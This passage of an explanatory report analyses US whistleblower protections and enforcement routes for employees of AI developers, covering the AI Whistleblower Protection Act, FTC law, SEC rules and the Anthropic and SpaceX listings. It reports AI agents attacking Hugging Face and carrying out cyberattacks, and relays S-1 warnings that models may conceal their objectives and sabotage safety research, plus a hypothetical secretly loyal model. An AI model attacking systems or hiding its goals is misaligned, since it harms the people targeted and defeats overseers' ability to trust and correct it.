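The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. Sayidali and colleagues say that a later version added contractors, but the 2025 text already includes them. The employer can be any business that pays someone for work, so the bill would cover a bank that uses AI as well as a company that develops it.

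A covered person may report an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". The first term means a lapse in security that could let someone acquire the most advanced AI technology, by theft or by other means. Poor protection of a frontier model's weights would be the obvious example. An AI violation can take either of two forms:

- a violation of any federal law that relates to, or happens during, the development, deployment or use of AI;
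- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The employee need only reasonably believe that the conduct qualifies. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts applying the "substantial and specific danger" test to federal employees have not required an imminent catastrophe for a disclosure to be protected.

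The bill protects reports to the attorney general, to regulatory and law enforcement agencies, and to members and committees of Congress. Those agencies would include the SEC and the FTC. The bill also protects reports to a supervisor, or to another person "working for the employer" who has authority to deal with the misconduct. It does not protect reports to journalists or outside safety researchers.

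Outside directors, who sit on the company's board but do not work for it, may not count either. This could be a serious gap if the company's leaders are responsible for the misuse, because the board may be the only body in the company with power over the chief executive.

Under the bill, an employee who suffers retaliation would complain to the Labor Department, and could take the case to federal court and request a jury if the department had not decided within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. She would have six years to sue, but she would first have to complain to the department under procedures borrowed from an aviation law, which allows only 90 days to file. The bill does not clearly replace that deadline, so an employee would be unwise to rely on the six years.

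No contract could waive these rights or force a whistleblower into arbitration before she seeks relief. AIWI describes the bill as making restrictive nondisclosure agreements unenforceable, which seems to go further than the text. The bill forbids retaliation against people who report and voids any waiver of that protection, but it does not forbid companies from putting silencing clauses in contracts. Rule 21F-17 does forbid such clauses for reports to the SEC.

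Under the bill, Kokotajlo would have had a good claim if OpenAI had cancelled his equity because he warned a congressional committee about a dangerous model. But he might have had no claim if it had done so because he refused to promise not to criticize the company, since he would not yet have reported anything.

| | SEC program | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the report | Possible securities violation | AI-related federal violation, danger or security lapse |
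| Protected recipients | SEC staff, for Rule 21F-17 | Agencies, Congress, the attorney general, managers |
| Silencing clause nobody has enforced | Can be a violation | Not clearly forbidden |
| Award | 10% to 30% of money collected | None |

An employee with evidence of investor fraud would still have to go to the SEC for an award.

### Would it cover misuse by leaders?

The bill would probably cover many reports of misuse by company leaders, though its drafters seem to have been thinking more about careless companies than scheming executives.

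Case B, in which a developer sells customers a model that is secretly loyal to the developer's leaders, fits well. Selling such a model without disclosing the loyalty may be a deceptive practice under the FTC Act. Because the FTC Act is a federal law, the employee could report a violation even if no investor had lost money. If the customers included the armed forces, she could also point to a danger to national security.

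In Case C, executives who trade shares based on a model's output may commit securities fraud, depending on where the information came from. But diverting the company's computing capacity may breach only their duties to the company, which generally fall under state law. If they also copied the model to their private venture, the employee might call that a security vulnerability, because the definition covers acquisition by any person, including by means other than theft.

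In Case A, the chief executive uses an unreleased model for a secret political influence campaign. The employee would have a strong claim to whistleblower protection if she reasonably believed that the campaign broke election law. Otherwise she would have to argue that it endangered public safety, public health or national security. Those categories do not include damage to democratic politics, so a modest campaign for a favored candidate might not qualify.

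The phrase "failure to appropriately respond" also fits this case awkwardly, because the chief executive is creating the danger himself. A sympathetic court could reason that someone who causes a danger and carries on has failed to respond to it, but a stricter court might want evidence that somebody had raised the problem and the company had ignored it. An employee could reduce that risk by reporting inside the company first, but that might alert the person she suspects.

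The bill would protect only the person who reports. It would not create an offense of leadership misuse or give any agency new power to stop it, though a congressional committee that received the report in Case A could hold hearings.

### From unanimous consent to a new Congress

Grassley chaired the Judiciary Committee, but the Senate sent the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. Twenty-two groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, wrote to that committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, in support of the bill. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a summary last updated in June 2026, still listed the May 2025 referral as the latest action.

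Grassley tried to bypass the committee. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. In late September, Grassley tried to use unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, but this also failed. Legal 500 does not name an objector.

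Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced in the next one. Democrats will then control both houses, while a Republican remains president. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects pressure for laws on frontier AI but considers their scope and timing uncertain under divided government.

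The change of majority won't necessarily hurt a proposal with sponsors from both parties. Scott Wiener, a newly elected California Democrat who wrote several of his state's AI laws, includes whistleblower protections in his plans for federal legislation. The protections could also pass as part of a larger bill. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act already has its own version, so the definitions in the eventual law may differ from Grassley's.

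## 2023 to 2026: the FTC and consumer-protection law

An employee with evidence that a developer is harming its customers, but no sign that it misled investors, would normally go to the FTC. But the agency does not pay for tips, and the FTC Act does not protect tipsters from being fired.

### How the two tests work

Congress banned deceptive practices without defining them. Under a 1983 FTC policy statement that courts have largely followed, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a material point. The FTC does not have to show that the company meant to mislead anyone, or that anyone lost money. If a developer promises customers that its staff cannot read their conversations, but its executives can, the promise is deceptive even if the person who wrote it believed it.

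Since 1994, the FTC Act itself has defined an unfair practice as one that causes, or is "likely" to cause, a substantial injury that consumers cannot avoid and that no benefit outweighs. The agency can therefore act before anyone is hurt. A substantial injury usually means lost money or a danger to health or safety, though a small loss to each of many people can count. Consumers may be unable to avoid an injury because the company hides what it is doing.

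The test does not require a false statement. In 2010, a federal appeals court applied it to Neovi, whose website let people create checks without properly verifying that they controlled the bank accounts. Fraudsters used the site to draw on other people's money. The court held Neovi responsible for the injury even though the victims had never dealt with the company.

The FTC used the same power over AI in December 2023, when it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition to spot suspected shoplifters without reasonable safeguards. The system produced false matches, and staff followed or confronted innocent customers. Rite Aid agreed not to use the technology for security for five years.

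Under the 1994 amendment, the FTC may consider public policy as evidence that a practice is unfair, but not as the primary basis for that finding. An employee who reports that an executive's misuse of a model harms democracy would still have to identify an injury to consumers.

### What the FTC offers an employee

Anyone can send the FTC a report through its ReportFraud website. The agency uses these reports to find cases and shares them with other law enforcement bodies, but it does not resolve them individually. The form is designed for people who have encountered a scam or a bad business practice, so an engineer with internal records would do better to have a lawyer contact the staff of the Bureau of Consumer Protection.

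The FTC Act has no equivalent of the SEC's award program, although Congress once considered rewards for a narrow group of cases. The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, which regulates commercial email, told the FTC to study a system that would pay informants at least 20% of the penalties collected from spammers. In a lukewarm report in 2004, the FTC advised that any rewards should go only to insiders with valuable information, be large enough to persuade them to come forward, and not depend on collecting a penalty. The SEC's awards do depend on collection, and a whistleblower who won one in 2025 received nothing. Congress did not create the system for spam cases.

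In 2021, Representatives Jan Schakowsky and Lori Trahan introduced an FTC Whistleblower Act, which would have protected whistleblowers from retaliation and offered them financial rewards. The bill expired when that Congress ended. Grassley's AI bill includes protection from retaliation but no financial rewards.

Some employees already have protection under other laws:

- California's Labor Code protects employees who report a suspected violation of state or federal law to a government agency. That includes a suspected violation of the FTC Act, and since OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, it is probably the most useful of these laws.
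- The Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protection for employees of listed companies extends to reports of securities fraud, wire fraud and certain other offenses made to any federal regulator, including the FTC.
- The Criminal Antitrust Anti-Retaliation Act of 2020 protects people who report price-fixing and similar crimes to the federal government or to a supervisor.

The order of reporting matters for an employee who might also have a securities complaint. If she goes to the FTC first and sends the same information to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC's rules let her keep the date of her FTC report. But if FTC investigators question her before she has gone to the SEC, her later tip may no longer count as voluntary.

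### The limits on money

Until 2021, the FTC regularly asked federal courts to make companies give up what they had earned from a deceptive practice. It relied on section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets a court issue a permanent injunction. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that section 13(b) does not authorize such payments. A lower court had ordered the payday lender in that case to pay about $1.27 billion.

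The FTC can still seek refunds when a company breaks a specific FTC rule. Otherwise it must first win an administrative case and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Companies also agree to pay in settlements. But a developer usually faces no civil penalty for a first offense that violates only the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices.

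Once a company is under an FTC order, it can face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, at the rate the FTC set in January 2025. A large service can commit a great many violations, so Zatko's allegation that Twitter had broken its earlier settlement was potentially expensive for the company. An employee of an AI developer has reason to check whether her company, or another business in the same group, is under such an order.

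Other remedies can hurt an AI company more than a fine. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo storage company accused of misleading users about facial recognition, delete the models it had built with their photos. Losing a model would be a severe punishment for a developer that has spent billions of dollars on training, but the FTC has never imposed this remedy on a leading developer of language models.

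### Federal programs that pay

The Justice Department has recently added two award programs. In August 2024 its Criminal Division began one of them, a three-year pilot that pays for information about certain corporate crimes when the government obtains more than $1 million through forfeiture. In May 2025 the department added fraud against federal programs and sanctions violations to the list of crimes.

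The Antitrust Division followed in July 2025 with a program it runs with the US Postal Service. It covers crimes such as price-fixing and bid-rigging, but only if they affect the Postal Service. AI developers that conspired to fix prices might fall under it if the Postal Service bought their products. The program would not cover a developer's secret abuse of its own model.

| Program | Violations covered | Usual award |
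|---|---|---|
| SEC | Securities law | 10% to 30% of money collected |
| Commodity Futures Trading Commission | Fraud and manipulation in futures and commodities | 10% to 30% of money collected |
| Treasury (FinCEN) | Money-laundering rules and sanctions | 10% to 30% of money collected |
| Internal Revenue Service | Unpaid federal tax | 15% to 30% of money collected |
| False Claims Act | Fraud against the federal government | 15% to 30% of the recovery |
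| Justice Department, corporate pilot | Listed crimes, including bribery and fraud on federal programs | Up to 30% of the first $100 million forfeited, and up to 5% of the next $400 million |
| Justice Department, antitrust | Antitrust crimes affecting the Postal Service | 15% to 30% of the criminal fine |

The corporate pilot gives the department complete discretion over whether to pay, whereas the SEC must pay anyone who meets its conditions. None of these programs covers deceiving consumers or misusing an AI model in itself. An employee with a consumer complaint may still find a program that pays if the company also sold the product to the government, because describing it falsely could violate the False Claims Act.

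### Shane Jones and the image generator

On March 6, 2024, Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, wrote to FTC chair Lina Khan about Copilot Designer, an image generator that ran on OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model. He did not work on the product and had tested it in his own time. CNBC reported that the tool had produced sexualized images of women in violent scenes and pictures of teenagers with assault rifles, sometimes from harmless prompts.

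Jones had already tried other routes. He reported the problem internally at Microsoft in December 2023, and the company referred him to OpenAI. When he published an open letter to OpenAI's board, Microsoft's lawyers told him to take it down, and he did. He then wrote to members of Congress.

Jones's letter to Khan suited the deception test well because it alleged that Microsoft marketed the generator as safe for everyone, including children, while knowing that it created harmful images. The generator's Android app was rated "E for Everyone". Jones asked for a warning and a more restrictive rating, and wanted Microsoft to withdraw the product until it had better safeguards. The FTC could have compared the rating with what Microsoft's own staff had reported, and would not have needed to find a deceived investor.

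Within days of the letter, Microsoft blocked several of the prompts CNBC had described, although others still produced violent images. The FTC confirmed receiving the letter but announced no case. Microsoft may therefore have changed the product more in response to publicity than to the FTC.

### From OpenAI's documents to exaggerated claims

The FTC was investigating OpenAI by July 2023, when *The Washington Post* published the agency's 20-page demand for documents. FTC staff asked whether the company had used unfair or deceptive practices in handling personal data, or had harmed people's reputations through false statements by ChatGPT. They also asked about a bug that had exposed some users' chats and payment details. The investigation has not led to a public case.

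The cases the FTC did bring were mostly against smaller companies. In September 2024 it announced five under the name Operation AI Comply. DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human one, agreed to pay $193,000. Three others involved businesses that promised customers easy income with the help of AI. In April 2025 the FTC accused Workado of advertising its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate when testing had found it to be 53% accurate.

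These are straightforward deception cases. An employee at a large developer could bring the FTC similar evidence, such as test results that contradict a published accuracy figure or a safety claim.

The fifth case, against the writing service Rytr, went further than the others. The FTC alleged that Rytr's tool could produce detailed customer reviews that bore little relation to what the user had typed, and that supplying it was unfair as well as deceptive. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented because he thought the FTC was condemning a tool for what some users might do with it. He later became chairman, and in December 2025 the FTC set aside the Rytr order. The agency's present leadership is therefore unlikely to treat a powerful model as unfair merely because somebody could misuse it. Ferguson's objection would not apply if a company were proven to have misused a model itself.

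### The inquiry of 2026

The broadest investigation became public on September 30, 2026. According to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), a senior FTC official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry into the dangers AI may pose to consumers. The official said Ferguson was already concerned about the companies before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but the attack had made the matter more urgent. The FTC planned to demand information and testimony from developers and from METR, a research group that tests AI systems and had examined some of the incidents.

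The inquiry concerns alleged "unfair or deceptive acts", according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), so it uses the FTC's power over both unfairness and deception. On October 14 the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, of more than 50 pages each. The demands cover safety incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026), which relays a report by Axios. Marketing materials and privacy policies would help the FTC prove deception, and records of incidents and safeguards would help it prove unfairness.

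On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from unnamed Anthropic executives. It said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. According to Infobae, Anthropic has warned prospective investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models. By November 4 the agency had announced no legal action against Anthropic or OpenAI. This inquiry is about risks to consumers. Keith (2026) points out in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the 2024 inquiry into AI partnerships was about competition.

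None of the reported subjects is misuse by a company's own leaders, but Ferguson has said that logs from the incidents showed AI systems following instructions, not acting on their own. If he is right, investigators will want to know who gave the instructions, and an employee who has seen an executive give improper ones could offer relevant information. The FTC could also demand the access logs she describes, which she may be unable to copy safely.

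She might doubt the agency's independence if the executive were close to the White House. President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in 2025, and in December 2026 the five-member commission had only two members, both Republicans, according to Boursorama's *La FTC s'intéresse à l'IA de Google dans les établissements scolaires*. Ferguson also helps lead the president's AI task force. But the FTC pursued this inquiry while Trump was calling fears about AI a hoax.

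### Suing to stop development

On November 12, 2026, the nonprofits Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. They want an order that would stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The FTC has never sought such an order.

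The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. A plaintiff can use it to enforce other laws, because a practice that breaks another law is also "unlawful" under this one. The nonprofits argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, which broadly means an unreasonable interference with a community's health or its use of property. They point to cyberattacks that AI agents have already carried out and to disasters that may follow.

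The plaintiffs' evidence comes largely from the defendants' own statements. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. These statements make a deception claim harder, because the companies have told the public about the danger, but they help a nuisance claim, because the plaintiffs can use them to show that the companies knew the risks.

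California law gives the nonprofits some support. In 2017 a state appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against former makers of lead paint, who had promoted it for use in homes although they knew it was dangerous. The nonprofits would presumably argue that AI developers are in the same position. But lead paint had already poisoned children, and most of the harm in the AI case has not yet happened. A judge would also have to weigh the value of AI, which millions of people use, against the risk.

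A federal judge in San Francisco considered a somewhat similar combination of claims in *Order Granting in Part, Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). Environmental groups had accused Exxon Mobil of creating a public nuisance and violating the Unfair Competition Law by promoting single-use plastics as disposable. Exxon won only part of its motion to dismiss, which is modest encouragement at most, because the ruling does not bind a state court and an order to halt a whole line of research would be far more drastic.

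Like private plaintiffs generally under this law, the nonprofits must also show that they lost money or property. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. The California Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss in 2023, in a doctors' association's suit against the insurer Aetna, but money spent on the lawsuit itself does not count.

In Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), Matthew Platkin, a former New Jersey attorney general who represents the nonprofits, calls it "patently illegal" to develop and release products that a company knows are unsafe "in any respect". That claim is broader than he needs, since companies lawfully sell cars and medicines that are unsafe in some respects. The stronger argument is that these particular risks are enormous and, by the companies' own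 account, not yet under control.

The suit was only weeks old at the start of December 2026, and no court had ruled on its theory. States are seeking similar remedies. Florida sued OpenAI in June over its claims about ChatGPT's safety and later asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October. They want financial penalties and a ban on self-improving models unless the company can ensure that those models are aligned with human values, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

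An employee's evidence could matter a great deal in any of these cases, especially if internal records showed that executives knew of a danger they had not disclosed. The nonprofits, however, are mainly concerned with AI that escapes human control. The order they want would stop the companies from building new models, but an executive could continue to misuse an existing one.

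## 2026: AI developers list their shares

SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed its shares in June 2026, and Anthropic followed on November 19. Employees of both companies can now compare what they see at work with detailed public statements to investors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act can also protect them if they report suspected fraud inside the company. OpenAI stayed private, so its employees have neither advantage, but the ban on investor fraud applies to all three companies.

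### What private developers already owed their investors

A private AI developer violates Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main rule against fraud, if it sells shares to a venture capital fund by deliberately deceiving the fund about an important fact, such as what the developer's model can do.

In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors in Manhattan alleged that Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, had raised more than $42 million by claiming that Nate's AI could complete online purchases without human help, except in unusual cases. According to the prosecutors, contract workers made the purchases by hand, and the app's real automation rate was effectively zero. In June 2024 the SEC had brought a similar case against Ilit Raz, founder of the AI recruiting start-up Joonko, alleging that she took at least $21 million from investors after lying about Joonko's customers and revenue.

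Listed companies have also exaggerated what their AI can do. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, while listed on Nasdaq, had claimed that its voice AI removed the need for restaurant staff to take drive-through orders, when the vast majority of orders needed human help. The SEC imposed no penalty, partly because of Presto's poor finances, so a whistleblower could not have earned an award from that order.

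An engineer could have exposed Nate or Presto with a log showing how often people did the work. Misuse by a company's leaders fits this pattern less easily, because an investor presentation is much more likely to describe what a model can do than who inside the company may use it.

The law also covers sales of employees' shares. In 2011 the SEC accused Stiefel Laboratories, a private skin-care company, of buying back its employees' shares at low prices while hiding that private equity firms had valued them much higher. If an AI developer arranges for outside funds to buy its employees' shares, it must not mislead the buyers either.

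For an employee of a private company, the practical difficulty is finding out what investors were told. Gruendel knew what Figure AI's investors had heard about its safety plan because he presented the plan to them himself, but most engineers never attend such meetings.

### The two listings

Anthropic (2026) announced on October 26 that it had filed its registration statement, which the SEC requires before a company offers shares to the public. It raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, according to The Tech Portal, which calls the offering the largest on record. SpaceX had raised $75 billion in June at $135 a share, and later sales of extra shares brought its total to $85.7 billion.

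Most of Anthropic's existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days to sell, and the co-founders up to 365. Other employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day. If an employee knows that her company has concealed serious misuse, and the news would lower the share price, selling before it comes out could be insider trading. The SEC might then treat her as a defendant as well as a witness.

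### What a listed company must tell the public

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue over a registration statement that was materially false or misleading when it took effect. They do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. The company has very few defences, but its directors, the executives who signed the document and the banks that sold the shares can escape liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care.

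Anthropic's investors may find this right hard to use. In *Slack v. Pirani* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled that investors must show that their shares were registered under the statement they are suing over. Because Anthropic's employees could sell shares not covered by that statement from the first day, people who bought on the exchange may not be able to tell which kind they bought. The SEC does not have to trace shares when it sues, so an employee's tip could lead to a case that investors would struggle to bring themselves.

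After the listing, a company has to keep publishing:

- **The annual report** describes the business and its risks, and contains audited accounts. Anthropic's first, for 2026, should be due by the end of March 2027.
- **Quarterly reports** update the accounts and any important change in the risks. SpaceX had to begin filing them within months of its listing.
- **Event reports** are generally due within four business days of certain events, such as a chief executive's departure or the company's finding that a cybersecurity incident is material. Misuse of a model is not itself on the list.

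Other disclosure rules apply more directly to self-dealing by leaders. A listed company must generally disclose any transaction worth more than $120,000 in which an executive, director or large shareholder has a material interest. It must also report its top executives' compensation, including personal benefits. In the hypothetical Case C, where leaders divert computing capacity to their private venture, an employee could check whether the company had disclosed the arrangement as a transaction of this kind or as compensation.

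The chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify that, to their knowledge, each annual and quarterly report contains no material falsehood, and that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about any fraud involving management, however small. Under a related criminal law, an executive who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 10 years, or up to 20 if the certification is willful.

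The same two executives are responsible for disclosure controls, the procedures that get relevant facts to the people who write the company's reports. At an AI developer, these could include a rule requiring the security team to tell the company's lawyers about serious unauthorized use of an unreleased model. If the team had instructions to leave out anything the chief executive did, an employee could report those instructions along with the misuse.

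Finally, the audit committee of a listed company must let employees submit concerns about accounting or auditing confidentially and anonymously. Its members must be independent of management, although a newly listed company has up to a year to comply fully. An engineer who suspects the chief executive may therefore be able to tell someone inside the company who does not report to him. But the rule covers only accounting and auditing, so the committee might not take a concern about a secret influence campaign unless the company accepts other complaints.

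### What Anthropic told investors about its models

The first page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the usual notice that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus. SEC staff can ask a company questions about its draft, but an employee can sometimes compare the draft with internal records that the staff have never seen.

Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its filing to risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, calls them perhaps the wildest disclosures ever from a company going public. A commentary on the blog thezvi complains that Anthropic played down the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. An employee with evidence would have many statements to compare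 it with, and whether a particular statement is true matters more than the tone.

According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it cannot guarantee it will correctly identify the capabilities it should restrict. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes a warning that Anthropic may discover some capabilities only after release and then have to withdraw or retrain the model. A bad release decision would therefore not show that Anthropic had deceived anyone. Evidence that its leaders had released a model without making any safety judgement would be much more serious.

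Anthropic also said its safeguards against misuse include strict guardrails and "trusted access programs", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports. But it warned that people might get around its classifiers and monitoring systems or inadvertently disable them, and that these systems might become outdated. In Case A, the chief executive has a model's safeguards removed and uses it to run an influence campaign. Investors would not learn from a warning about accidental disabling that someone had removed the safeguards on purpose.

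Anthropic was unusually frank about its reliance on its own models, which write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research. According to Nolan, the company warned that misbehaving models could undermine this work, introduce weaknesses into its systems or corrupt the training of later models. It also said that its models had become better at concealing their objectives, which could make it harder to measure whether they behave as intended.

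These warnings are about what the models might do by themselves, but in Case B the company's leaders train a model to secretly serve them. An investor who read that a model might hide its objectives would not have learned that executives had chosen those objectives and ordered the model to hide them.

Anthropic named insiders as a security risk, but it seems to have meant thieves and spies. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes warnings that someone might take a job at the company under a false identity to steal its secrets, and that outsiders might pressure employees into sharing data. A chief executive, by contrast, might misuse a model he is fully entitled to use.

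### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors cannot consider only what earns shareholders money. They also have to weigh the effects of the company's conduct on other people, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Two groups have much more power over the company than its public shareholders do.

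The seven co-founders jointly own a company that holds a single Class F share, and that share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Each founder who remains in the group has one vote on how to use the share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Chief executive Dario Amodei therefore has one of the seven votes.

The other group is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. It elects four of the seven directors and can remove them. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, but a majority of the board normally could. The founders choose the remaining directors through their shareholding. According to thezvi, they can also overrule the trust if the employees support them.

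This arrangement offers some protection against one rogue founder, since six others share the founders' vote and the trust chooses most of the board. It offers less if the founders act together, especially with their employees' support. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic also has a board committee on safety and risk, with two outside members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. Employees could sensibly report an executive's misuse of a model to them. But Anthropic has used an exemption in Nasdaq's rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on the nominations and governance committee.

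Anthropic warned investors that the interests of the founders and the trust might differ from those of other shareholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. That warning would not help much in defending a founder accused of using a model for his own benefit, because telling investors that interests may differ does not disclose that he has already put his own first.

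### Facts, aims and warnings

An employee who wants to show that a prospectus misled investors should start with its statements of fact, because general aims are harder to prove false and warnings can protect the company by telling investors what might go wrong. But a warning can also mislead if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility.

| What Anthropic told investors | Kind of statement | Evidence that might contradict it |
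|---|---|---|
| The founders' share carries 50.1% of the votes | Fact | A secret agreement giving someone else control of it |
| Guardrails and access programs are designed to block misuse | Fact about their design | Instructions to exempt an executive's political allies |
| Models increasingly perform safety research | Fact, but imprecise | Records showing that they do hardly any |
| Anthropic develops AI for humanity's long-term benefit | Aim | Proof that leaders never meant to pursue it |
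| Someone may disable safeguards inadvertently | Warning | An earlier order to disable them deliberately |
| Poor allocation of computing capacity may hurt the business | Warning | Capacity that leaders have already diverted to themselves |

The evidence in the last column is hypothetical. An employee who found such evidence would still have to explain why it mattered to investors. If the chief executive used $10 million of Anthropic's computing capacity for a private venture, that sum would be about 0.001% of the $1.1 trillion at which the offering valued the company's outstanding shares. It might matter more to investors because the chief executive took it, but the SEC would have to argue that.

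SpaceX's risk section was shorter. According to Boston 25 News, it took up 38 of more than 250 pages, and it had to cover rockets and a satellite network as well as AI. Page count doesn't measure honesty, but an xAI engineer may find fewer statements to check against her own records. She may also have more trouble showing that misuse of an xAI model mattered to people buying shares in SpaceX, which was worth about $1.77 trillion at its offer price.

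Anthropic, a competitor of SpaceX's AI business, disclosed in its prospectus that it had agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion for computing capacity under contracts running into 2029, Hindustan Times reports. Employees at both companies may therefore be able to tell when either one describes the contracts inaccurately.

### Two laws against retaliation

A company's listing most helps employees who report suspected fraud to their managers, because Sarbanes-Oxley then covers them. The act also covers any subsidiary whose results appear in the listed company's accounts, and xAI should be one of these. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the act covers employees of a listed company's contractors. The ruling could help someone at an outside firm that tests Anthropic's models, though lower courts have often required the fraud to involve the listed company.

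The act covers an employee only if she reasonably believes that she is reporting mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a violation of an SEC rule, or a violation of a federal law against defrauding shareholders. A warning that a model is dangerous does not qualify by itself.

Wire fraud broadens the list because its victims can be customers. The Labor Department's review board decided in 2011, in *Sylvester v. Parexel*, that a report of wire fraud need not involve shareholders to be protected, though some courts have taken a narrower view. In Case B, an employee who reported that the company was selling customers a secretly disloyal model might therefore be protected even if the company had told investors the truth.

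The Dodd-Frank Act protects employees of private companies too, but only after they have reported to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty, said he was fired for reporting suspected securities violations to senior managers. In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that he was not a whistleblower under Dodd-Frank because he had not told the SEC. He had also missed the deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint, so he could not rely on that law.

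| | Sarbanes-Oxley | Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Listed companies, their consolidated subsidiaries and their contractors | Listed and private companies |
| Who must receive the report | A supervisor, an internal investigator, a federal agency or Congress | The SEC, in writing, before the retaliation |
| Subject | Listed kinds of fraud or SEC rule violations | Possible securities violations |
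| Deadline | 180 days | Six years, or three from learning the key facts, with a limit of ten |
| Where the case begins | Labor Department, with a move to federal court possible after 180 days without a final decision | Federal court |
| Pay | Back pay with interest | Double back pay with interest |
| Other remedies | Reinstatement, legal costs and other losses, which can include distress | Reinstatement and legal costs |
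| Link between report and punishment | The report contributed to the decision | The employer acted "because of" the report, often a harder test |
| Arbitration clause signed in advance | Cannot block a lawsuit | Courts have enforced some |

An employee of a listed company can use both Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank. Once she has reported to the SEC, Dodd-Frank also protects the complaints that Sarbanes-Oxley covers, including those to her manager. At OpenAI, by contrast, an employee who reports investor fraud only to her manager generally has neither protection and would have to rely on state law.

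Some people miss the 180-day deadline because they spend months negotiating with their employer or looking for a lawyer. If Anthropic dismissed someone on December 1, 2026, she would have until the end of May 2027 to complain to the Labor Department. The period generally starts when she learns of the decision, which may be before her last day at work.

### What an employee has to prove

Trevor Murray analyzed mortgage-backed securities for the Swiss bank UBS, and SEC rules required him to certify that his research reflected his own views. He said two leaders of the bank's trading desk had pressured him to make the research more favorable to their business. He told his supervisor, and UBS fired him in 2012. A jury awarded him about $900,000 under Sarbanes-Oxley, but a federal appeals court threw out the verdict because the judge had not told the jurors that Murray had to prove "retaliatory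 intent".

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024). An employee has to show that her report was a contributing factor in the decision to punish her, but not that her employer acted out of hostility or a wish for revenge. The employer can still win if it proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report.

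*Murray* helps employees of AI developers because a company might remove a whistleblower without any ill will towards her. For example, an executive might like and respect an engineer but move her off an important project because her reports are making investors nervous. Under *Murray*, the company could not use his good opinion of her as a defence.

Murray lost his verdict in February 2025, when the appeals court ordered a new trial by two votes to one. The trial judge had told the jury that a contributing factor could be anything that "tended to affect in any way" UBS's decision. The majority thought this too loose, because a report must actually have helped cause the dismissal. An employee therefore benefits from keeping emails that connect her report to her dismissal, along with good performance reviews from before the report.

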